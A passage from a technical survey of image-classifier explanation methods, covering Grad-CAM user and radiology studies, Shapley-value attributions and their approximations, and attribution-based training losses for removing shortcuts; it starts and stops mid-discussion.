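Selvaraju and colleagues also looked at maps for images that VGG-16 had misclassified, and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such explanations are useful to a researcher who wants to understand a mistake. But a reasonable-looking explanation could make the mistake harder to catch for a user who doesn't know the prediction is wrong.

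Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with crowd workers, using 50 people for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw four heatmaps for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class, then the class the network had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the heatmaps. The results for Grad-CAM were:

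| Task | Images | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | Bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Believed the prediction | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class from four | Bird species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the correct class from four | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's choice from four | Bird species | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Picked the network's choice from four | ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

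Participants believed wrong predictions about birds almost as often as right ones. When the network misidentified a bird, they could identify the species it had chosen about half the time, but they identified the correct species hardly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The heatmaps evidently gave participants some information about what the network had chosen but very little about whether it was right.

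Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well a heatmap located the object, so the localisation scores that researchers often report are a poor guide to how people will respond. When Kim and colleagues ran the ImageNet test again with class names shown, the share of correct picks fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%, for images the network had classified correctly. They suggest the names may have drawn people towards heatmaps that covered the named object neatly. A difference this small could also be chance.

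These participants were not bird experts, and specialists might do better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a study in which three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But the heatmaps always came second, so familiarity with the images could account for part of both gains. The brightest point of the heatmap fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. A heatmap that marks the lesion can help a radiologist without showing whether the network's evidence was sound.

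### Heatmaps and radiologists

Chest X-rays allow a more direct comparison, because radiologists can mark where a disease is visible. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven saliency methods with outlines that two radiologists drew for ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but it overlapped the reference outlines 26.6% less than the three radiologists did, and its brightest point fell inside them 29.4% less often.

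The gap was widest for lung lesions, and the heatmaps generally did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation. Radiologists disagree about outlines, and their best average overlap for any finding was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

Saporta and colleagues explain that a poor localisation score doesn't necessarily mean the network was looking in the wrong places. The network may have relied on the wrong evidence and the map shown this faithfully, the network may have relied on the right evidence and the map misrepresented it, or both may have failed. In the second case, a user might reject a sound network.

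In the same study, the network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.969. This is the probability that the network scores a random image with a device above a random image without one. Yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. A standard DenseNet ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients shouldn't be the cause. The network may have used something that tends to accompany devices, or its early layers may have moved evidence away from the device's position. Covering the device and measuring the change in score would help to show which happened.

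The coarse grid is another possible cause. Saporta and colleagues describe 14 by 14 heatmaps enlarged to images about 2,000 pixels wide, which makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. A heatmap with a fixed scale extends past the edges of a target as small as a nodule. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray system developed in Thailand, the heatmaps located 83.41% of nodules, but only 13% of the highlighted area lay on the nodule.

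The reference marks have weaknesses too. According to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in the widely used ChestX-ray14 dataset, after seeing which finding to look for.

Saporta and colleagues also found that heatmaps overlapped the reference more when the network was more confident, though the correlation was only 0.285. They suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use alongside confident predictions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the heatmap adds any information beyond the model's confidence. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and evaluated them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.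 On the Stanford images, the brightest point of Grad-CAM fell on the finding in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

To measure plausibility without knowing where a disease was, they used

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

A heatmap spread evenly over the image has $E=1$. If 80% of the attribution falls in a chest region that covers half the image, $E=1.6$. They then checked whether correct positive findings had higher values than false alarms. The AUROC for this comparison is 0.5 when a measure is useless. For the DenseNet, the results were:

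| Test images | Heatmap plausibility ($E$) | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Plausibility was useful only in Hanoi, and confidence was more useful even there. When Chapagai and colleagues combined confidence with a check on whether the network's prediction stayed the same for a mirrored image, adding plausibility brought no meaningful gain at any site. In Hanoi it made the DenseNet's error detector worse. At the NIH, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for the other signals, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, probably in large part because the two sites had a different mix of findings.

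Chapagai and colleagues argue that plausibility helps so little because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence is in the chest, just as it is for real disease. Their measure is crude, since it counts a heatmap on the wrong lung as plausible. A stricter measure would require knowing where the disease is, which nobody knows in advance for a new patient.

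Clinicians' ratings of heatmaps are a common form of validation. For *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from correct classifications. Without ratings for the network's mistakes, we cannot tell whether the network is more likely to be correct when its heatmap looks plausible.

### Different networks, different heatmaps

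Researchers sometimes hope to learn about a task, or about people, from the heatmaps of a network that performs well. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this hope on judgements of how authentic an image looks. They used 1,367 AI-generated images with ratings from 25 people. To predict the average rating, they added a small set of new layers to each of six existing image networks and trained only those layers, ten times per network.

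The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63. Repeated training runs of the same architecture produced very similar Grad-CAM maps, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the six architectures and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. Maps from different architectures agreed much less, even when the architectures predicted the ratings about equally well. For maps made by masking small patches of the image, agreement between architectures was close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks.

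Heatmaps from the same architecture agreed closely, but the feature maps were identical in all ten runs, so only the new layers could make the heatmaps differ. Training the whole network each time might have produced more variation. Some of the disagreement between architectures may come from the heatmap methods, since masking individual patches produces noisy maps.

But at least part of it reflected a real difference in what the networks had learned. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict one by tracking the other. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four networks kept a modest one (0.15 to 0.24). The VGG heatmaps were among the most stable,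 but they could not have revealed that these networks were tracking quality, because a heatmap shows which regions matter to a prediction and not which property of those regions matters.

A single network's heatmap is weak evidence about which cues people use, even if the network predicts their answers well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a model that answers questions about photographs with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was above chance, but only 0.136.

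Disagreement between architectures is less of a problem for someone auditing a particular network, because two networks can rely on different evidence and both have faithful heatmaps. But the audit's findings can't be carried over to another network, even one with the same accuracy. If a hospital replaces its classifier, reassuring heatmaps from the old one are no evidence that the new one avoids the same shortcut.

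## Shapley attributions and how they compare with Grad-CAM

In the earlier example of a gull on a lake, covering only the beak or only the feet did not change the score, although together they accounted for most of it. The Shapley value handles such overlaps by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each feature contributes.

### Dividing a score between features

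Suppose again that either the beak or the feet raise the probability of "waterbird" by 0.6, that having both adds nothing more, and that the lake adds 0.3. The three features can be added in six orders. The beak adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before the feet and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The feet get 0.3 by the same reasoning, and the lake gets 0.3 because it adds that much in every order.

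The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let $D$ be the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a subset $S$ would win without the others. The value of player $i$ is an average over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S^i_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(S^i_\pi)\big],$$

where $S^i_\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same players before $i$. Grouping them gives the more common formula:

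$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
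- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between having all the players and having none.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in those two games.

With integrated gradients, efficiency is called completeness. In the example, the three values of 0.3 add up to the full 0.9.

The axioms are a good argument for using the Shapley value to divide the whole score among the features, but they don't show that a person needs the score divided. For example, removing the lake lowers the probability by 0.3 and removing the beak doesn't change it, yet both have the same Shapley value.

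### Players, baseline and output

To apply Shapley values to an image, we must first choose the players. An exact calculation for $n$ players takes $2^n$ runs of the network, which is too many if each pixel is a player. Even a 10 by 10 image would take tens of trillions of years at a billionth of a second per run, according to *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022). A common solution is to use superpixels, blocks of pixels that appear and disappear together. Cutting a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid gives 196 players, each 16 pixels wide. The cells of a late feature map can also serve as players. Larger players require fewer runs but give less detail, since a block that contains both a beak and some water gets one value for the two.

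The next choice is the baseline, which might be black, the average training image, or content from other images.

The last choice is the output to divide, usually the class score or the probability. Cai proves that this choice changes what a Grad-CAM map explains. Let $E_k$ be the map for class $k$ before the final ReLU, made from the class score, and let $p_k$ be the probability of that class. The map made from the probability of class $c$ is then

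$$E^{\text{prob}}_c=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

Regions that raise the scores of all the likely classes equally cancel out, so this map shows why the network preferred one class to its rivals. But the map fades when the network is nearly certain, because every other $p_k$ is close to zero. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the map failed to highlight the animal. Cai therefore adds the class score to the logarithm of the probability and explains the sum.

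### KernelSHAP and faster approximations

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as part of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It replaces the sum over all subsets with a regression on a sample of them:

1. Divide the image into $d$ regions and choose a baseline.
2. Draw a random subset of the regions, recorded as a list $s$ of ones for visible regions and zeros for hidden ones. The probability of drawing a subset with $|s|$ visible regions is proportional to
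$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|s|}\,|s|\,(d-|s|)}.$$
3. Fill the hidden regions with the baseline, run the network and record the output $v(s)$.
4. After many draws, find the attributions $\phi$ that minimise the average of $\big(v(s)-v(\mathbf 0)-s^\top\phi\big)^2$, while requiring them to add up to $v(\mathbf 1)-v(\mathbf 0)$. Here $\mathbf 1$ stands for the whole image and $\mathbf 0$ for the fully hidden one.

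The formula in step 2, known as the Shapley kernel, gives more weight to images that are almost empty or almost complete. With 196 regions, a draw with one visible region is about 49 times as likely as a draw with exactly half of them visible. If the regression includes every subset, weighted this way, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on masked images. In the gull example, the linear model correctly gives 0.3 to each feature, but it predicts 0.3 for the beak alone, where the network gives 0.6, and 0.6 for the beak with the lake, where the network gives 0.9. More samples can't remove these errors, because no sum of separate contributions can represent two features that substitute for each other.

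A simpler estimate averages over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on SHAP, found regression much more accurate than this sampling on two nonlinear decision trees. In *FastSHAP* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found sampling more efficient on three tabular datasets. To reach the same accuracy, regression with KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model, while sampling needed 300 to 1,000. Which estimator needs fewer runs evidently depends on the model.

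Both are slow for images. In tests by Jethani and colleagues on Imagenette, a collection of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes to process 1,000 images, while Grad-CAM took 18 seconds.

Gradient-based approximations are much faster. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used one that averages integrated gradients over baseline images $x'$ drawn from a set $\mathcal D$:

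$$\phi_i=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right].$$

Integrated gradients can differ from the Shapley values even when the integral is exact. For $f=x_1x_2^2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because $f$ stays at 0 when only one input changes from 0 to 1. DeepSHAP, another approximation, passes differences between the image and a set of background images back through the network. It took 6 minutes for the same 1,000 photographs.

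FastSHAP moves the heavy computation into training. Jethani and colleagues first train a surrogate, a copy of the classifier that learns to reproduce the original's outputs when parts of the image are hidden. They then train a second network, the explainer, to produce a 14 by 14 grid of attributions for each class. In each training step, they draw an image, a class and a random subset of regions, and add up the explainer's attributions for the visible regions. The loss is the squared difference between this total and the change in the surrogate's output. It has the same form as KernelSHAP's regression, so a sufficiently flexible explainer that minimises it and meets the efficiency condition gives the Shapley values, even though training uses no precomputed Shapley values.

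The trained explainer took 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 Imagenette photographs, after 146 minutes of training. Including training time, it becomes faster than KernelSHAP after about 135 images, and faster than Grad-CAM after more than half a million. In the image experiments, Jethani and colleagues didn't force the attributions to add up to the output, and they couldn't check them against exact Shapley values, which take too long to compute.

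Teneggi and colleagues avoid approximation in a special case, where an image belongs to a class if at least one part of it contains the right object. Their method, h-Shap, splits the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs of the network. It discards the quadrants with a value of zero and splits the others again. Following one branch down to a single pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 image takes at most 160 runs. In practice the user has to stop earlier, because the network no longer classifies a very small piece of an infected cell as infected.

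### Grad-CAM as an approximate Shapley value

Cai connects the two families of methods by treating each position in a late feature map as a player. When a player is absent, the activations of all channels at that position are zero. Let $X$ be the full set of activations and $X_S$ the set with every position outside $S$ at zero. Cai approximates the score of any subset by a straight line from the full image:

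$$S_c(X_S)\approx S_c(X)+\nabla S_c(X)\cdot(X_S-X).$$

Under this approximation, adding position $j$ changes the score by the same amount whichever positions are already present. The average over orders is therefore simply that amount:

$$\phi_j=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_j}\,A^k_j.$$

Before its final ReLU, HiResCAM uses a linear approximation of the class score to score each position. It multiplies each activation at that position by the class score's derivative with respect to it, then sums over channels. Grad-CAM computes the same sum but replaces each derivative with its channel's average. If the layer feeds directly into global average pooling and one linear layer, the linear approximation is exact, and both methods give the true Shapley values of the positions.

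In other networks, the theorem supports HiResCAM more than Grad-CAM. Cai classes Grad-CAM as a method that averages the derivatives, so the theorem relates Grad-CAM's map to the approximate Shapley values but doesn't show that they are equal. The players are also positions in a feature map, so a position can get credit for evidence that the early layers brought in from elsewhere in the image.

Cai defends the averaging by arguing that derivatives in a deep network can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps reliably keep the spatial layout of the image. A single weight per channel preserves more of that layout, although the values are then no longer Shapley values. If the noise is independent across positions, averaging over a 14 by 14 grid makes it 14 times smaller. But averaging also removes the real differences between positions, so it helps only where these are smaller than the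 noise.

### Where the straight line fails

The approximation is most accurate near the full image, but the Shapley value also depends on images with most of the players missing. An example with two patches shows the difference. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a patch is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose both are present. If the output is 1 only when both patches are present, it is $x_1x_2$. Each derivative is 1, so gradient times input gives each patch 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. If either patch is enough, the output is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Both derivatives are 0 because each patch is redundant while the other is present, so gradient times input gives each patch 0. Each patch's Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases.

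Cai's ShapleyCAM adds a second-order term, which uses the rate at which each derivative changes as the other inputs change. For patches, the formula is

$$\phi_j\approx x_j\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}-\frac12\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right).$$

When the network needs both patches, the mixed second derivative is 1, and each patch gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When either is enough, the mixed derivative is −1, and each gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The correction is exact because neither formula contains a product of more than two inputs. With three patches it breaks down:

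| Output with all patches present | Gradient times input | With the second-order term | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both of two patches | 1 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Needs either of two patches | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Needs all of three patches | 1 each | 0 each | 1/3 each |
| Needs any one of three patches | 0 each | 0 each | 1/3 each |

ShapleyCAM has a more basic problem with ReLU networks, whose class scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. In the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, where either input alone can raise the output to 1, ShapleyCAM would still give both inputs zero when both are 1. When Cai applies the method to a ReLU network, the second-order term comes entirely from the logarithm of the output probability. The term can therefore correct for competition between classes, but not for features,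 such as a beak and feet, that substitute for each other inside the network.

### Objections to Shapley attributions

A Shapley value measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change how features rank. With a black baseline, for example, black regions get no credit, as with integrated gradients. One can reply that a region's contribution is undefined until someone specifies what it is compared with, and that whoever chooses the baseline should report it. Grad-CAM has the same difficulty, but it is less visible. In Cai's account, Grad-CAM's baseline is a feature map of all zeros, which the user does not choose.

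KernelSHAP also runs the network on images with large parts missing, and these may resemble nothing in the training data. FastSHAP responds to this problem by using a surrogate trained on such images. When Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with the surrogate instead of a baseline of zeros, the deletion score on Imagenette improved from 0.68 to 0.61 (lower is better). However, they ran the test with another network trained on masked images, and this may have favoured the surrogate.

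The surrogate creates a different problem when features are correlated. It learns to predict the original network's output from only the visible part of the image, and it can do this by inferring the hidden part. Suppose a network outputs 1 for any lake and 0 for any forest, regardless of the bird. Half the images show waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of all images. In a picture of a gull on a lake, the two players are the bird and the background. If the absent player is filled in at random from other images, the bird never affects the output, so its attribution is 0 and the lake's is 0.5.

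Given only the gull, a perfect surrogate would output 0.95, because there is probably a lake behind it. Adding the gull first therefore raises the output from 0.5 to 0.95, while adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.225. The lake gets 0.275, which is almost the same, although the network relies completely on the background. Jethani and colleagues present this behaviour as an advantage, because the attributions reflect the information that each feature carries. But it can hide a shortcut from someone looking for one. Random filling avoids this error but produces unnatural images, such as a gull pasted into a forest.

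*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The proof, which has been checked by computer, depends on there being equally good models that use different features. If one model relies on the lake and another on the bird, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. This seriously limits what attributions can show about which features matter in the data. It matters less to someone auditing one trained network, who doesn't need the ranking to hold for others.

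Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Their example has three binary features. If the first is 1, the output equals the second, and if the first is 0, the output equals the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing the first two features guarantees this output, and no minimal set includes the third, so the third is irrelevant. But if absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the third feature's Shapley value is 1/8.

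The third feature gets a nonzero value because the calculation includes subsets in which the switch is absent. In half of those cases the third feature determines the output, so it is not a dummy player and the axioms don't require its value to be zero. The Shapley value describes the feature's average effect as other features are included or left out, while relevance in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense concerns what guarantees this particular output. Their objection applies most strongly to reading a ranking of Shapley values as a list of what mattered to one prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for Boolean functions with any number of variables. In Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, the approximate rankings from SHAP almost never matched the exact ones.

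The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to exact SHAP values because they are complete and linear. Completeness causes trouble even with only one feature, because a complete method has to give that feature the difference between the output and the baseline output, which doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the actual input. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases.

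Plain gradients aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they correctly identify sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Grad-CAM isn't complete in general either, so the theorem about complete methods doesn't apply to it, or to HiResCAM and ShapleyCAM in networks where their values don't add up to the score. This isn't evidence that these methods work. Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but when they tested predictions about individual pixels on three image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a relative of KernelSHAP) did about as badly as SHAP and integrated gradients, and all were close to random guessing. They recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead, which is reliable but takes a lot of computation. With ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, they estimate that detecting sensitivity more than 90% of the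 time would take roughly 20,000 runs.

### Direct comparisons

Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on deletion and insertion, using 1,000 images per dataset. They scored each method by the share of images for which an evaluation network still made the original prediction, averaged over different amounts of deletion or insertion. They trained this network on randomly masked images, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs.

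| Method | CIFAR-10 deletion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 insertion (higher is better) | Imagenette deletion (lower is better) | Imagenette insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

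FastSHAP beat Grad-CAM in all four columns, though on Imagenette deletion the difference was within the margin of error. Grad-CAM beat both versions of KernelSHAP on deletion, despite having no comparable theory behind it. You can't tell much from a method's axioms about how well a noisy estimate of it will rank the regions of a real image. FastSHAP had an advantage because it is trained to produce attributions that predict the output on masked images, which is close to what the test measures.

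Teneggi and colleagues compared h-Shap with Grad-CAM on finding crosses among other geometric shapes, malaria parasites in blood samples, and green lights in traffic scenes. Grad-CAM was faster, but h-Shap's maps matched the marked objects more closely. For the crosses, this is good evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers placed the shapes independently and nothing else in the image predicted the label. In the traffic scenes, a network could have learned to use other cues, and a map that correctly showed them would have scored lower.

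Cai's benchmarks cover the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and twelve networks. For VGG-16, the results for the last feature maps before pooling were:

| Method | Average brightness of the map | Fall in probability after deletion | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random channel weights | 16.84 | 15.07 | 46.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.06 | 38.68 | 78.14 |
| ShapleyCAM | 29.86 | 38.76 | 78.25 |
| HiResCAM | 27.90 | 35.66 | 78.39 |
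| ShapleyCAM without averaging | 27.76 | 35.82 | 78.49 |

A larger fall after deletion is better. The combined score is higher for a map that keeps the class probability high when only the highlighted parts remain, stays similar when recomputed from those parts, and covers little of the image.

The second-order term improves the combined score by only about 0.1 points, and the score for ResNet-50 rises only from 78.64 to 78.77. Gains this small would be expected if the term captures only the interactions that come from softmax. ShapleyCAM needs only one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, it took 40 minutes to process the whole set, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM.

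Grad-CAM beats HiResCAM by three points in the deletion column, but this is only weak support for Cai's defence of averaging. The test dims each pixel in proportion to its value in the heatmap, so a brighter map removes more of the image, and Grad-CAM's maps are brighter. HiResCAM is slightly ahead on the combined score, which penalises this. Cai also warns that such measures are easy to game. A map that gives the same weight to every pixel except one scores nearly perfectly on three of the benchmark's six measures.

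Two recent studies of malaria images show how different Grad-CAM and SHAP maps can look. Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that, on a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the parasite, while SHAP scattered high values across the cell. But on all three CNNs they tested, both methods did better than random ordering on insertion and deletion tests. A map that looks like noise may still contain useful information about which regions matter.

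In a small study, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (November 2026), Bitew, Almaw and colleagues measured how closely Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP agreed on 2,847 crops from 250 microscope images. They kept the top quarter of the pixels in each map. The highlighted areas had an average overlap of 0.57, where 1 means identical, and the rank correlation between the maps was 0.51. Two areas of this size with that overlap share about 73% of their pixels, whereas random selections would share 25%. The crops were tight around the parasites, so any two methods that favour the centre would agree better than chance.

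Bitew and colleagues also report that predictions were right 89.5% of the time when Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME all supported them, and 73.8% of the time when none did. This is weaker evidence for combining methods than it seems. A map counted as support if its overlap with the marked parasite was at least 0.5, whether or not it resembled the other maps. Because every map highlighted exactly a quarter of the crop, none could reach that threshold when the parasite's box filled less than an eighth of the crop or more than half. The number of supporting maps therefore partly reflects the parasite's size. About 60% of the crops also came from images used to train the classifiers. On 60 held-out images, predictions supported by at least two methods were still 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.8).

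### Choosing a method for the question

For the gull, four reasonable measures of importance give different answers even with no noise or estimation error:

| Measure | Beak | Feet | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature to an empty image | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Removing it from the full image | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Derivative times activation, as in HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

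To test whether the network needs the lake, a researcher can remove it and run the network again. Shapley values are suited to accounting for the whole score, including the part that comes from overlapping features. HiResCAM shows where small changes in the late activations would affect the score, scaled by how active each position is. Grad-CAM gives a blurrier version of the same information, but it takes little compute, so it is useful for searching many images for something to test.

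The choice of players can remove some of the disagreement. If the beak and the feet form a single player, "bird", its Shapley value is 0.6 and the lake's is 0.3. Each value is also the effect of adding or removing that player. The calculation takes only four runs of the network, but someone first has to mark where the bird is.

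## Turning a heatmap into a training loss

Once someone has marked where the bird is, the mark can also guide training. An attribution loss adds a penalty on the network's heatmap to the usual classification loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{class}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{expl}}\big(R_\theta(x),M\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its prediction on image $x$, $y$ for the label and $R_\theta(x)$ for the heatmap. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the target region and 0 outside, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) write the objective in this form and add the condition that the explanation method is "truthful". If it isn't, training may improve the heatmap without changing the evidence the network uses.

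### Penalising the input gradient

Much of the later work builds on Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who penalised the input gradient. An annotator marks the input values that should not matter, and the loss grows with the network's sensitivity to them:

$$L=-\sum_n\log p_{n,y_n}+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(a_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

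For image $n$, $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$, $y_n$ is the correct class, and $a_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked input value $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. An image without marks adds nothing to the middle term, so annotators don't need to mark every image.

Ross and colleagues penalize large gradients in regions the network should ignore, but they don't reward large gradients in the relevant regions, because a gradient can rightly be small when the network is sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. If the network gives every class the same probability, the gradients of the log probabilities cancel and the penalty is zero, wherever the evidence lies. Only the classification loss keeps training away from that solution.

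They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small fully connected network classified 96% of test images correctly on ordinary digits. On Decoy MNIST, it classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. Test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits when the squares were marked as irrelevant and the penalty was applied.

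In a smaller test, two rules classified the images equally well, one based on the corners and one on the top row. Ordinary training consistently found the corner rule, but penalising the network for relying on the corners made it learn the top-row rule. This required marking the corners on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for people who don't know which inputs to mark as irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains again, and leaves an expert to choose among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy achieved on ordinary digits.

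*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeated the decoy test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The decoys lowered test accuracy from 89.1% to 58.3%. The input-gradient penalty restored it to 89.4%, but a version of the penalty that used Grad-CAM reached only 78.6%. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse for images 28 pixels wide, where a decoy and a sleeve can fall in the same cell.

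### When the penalty must remove the shortcut

In a linear model, penalizing the attribution to a feature also reduces the model's reliance on it. Suppose the score is $S=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures the bird and $x_2$ measures the lake. The gradient on $x_2$ is $w_2$ for every image, so the same number measures both the attribution to the lake and the model's reliance on it. If the penalty brings $w_2$ to zero, the score becomes $w_1x_1$, and changing the lake can't affect it.

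Suppose that every training image has $x_1=x_2=y$, where $y$ is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, as in the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. The average squared error is then $(1-w_1-w_2)^2$. It is zero for any two weights that sum to 1, including $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, which classify by background alone. Adding $\lambda w_2^2$, with any positive $\lambda$, leaves a single minimum at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, where the classifier uses only the bird.

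A shortcut that predicts the label better than the intended evidence is harder to remove. Let $x_1$ be $y$ plus noise with a variance of 1, while $x_2$ still equals $y$ exactly. The loss becomes

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2+\lambda w_2^2,$$

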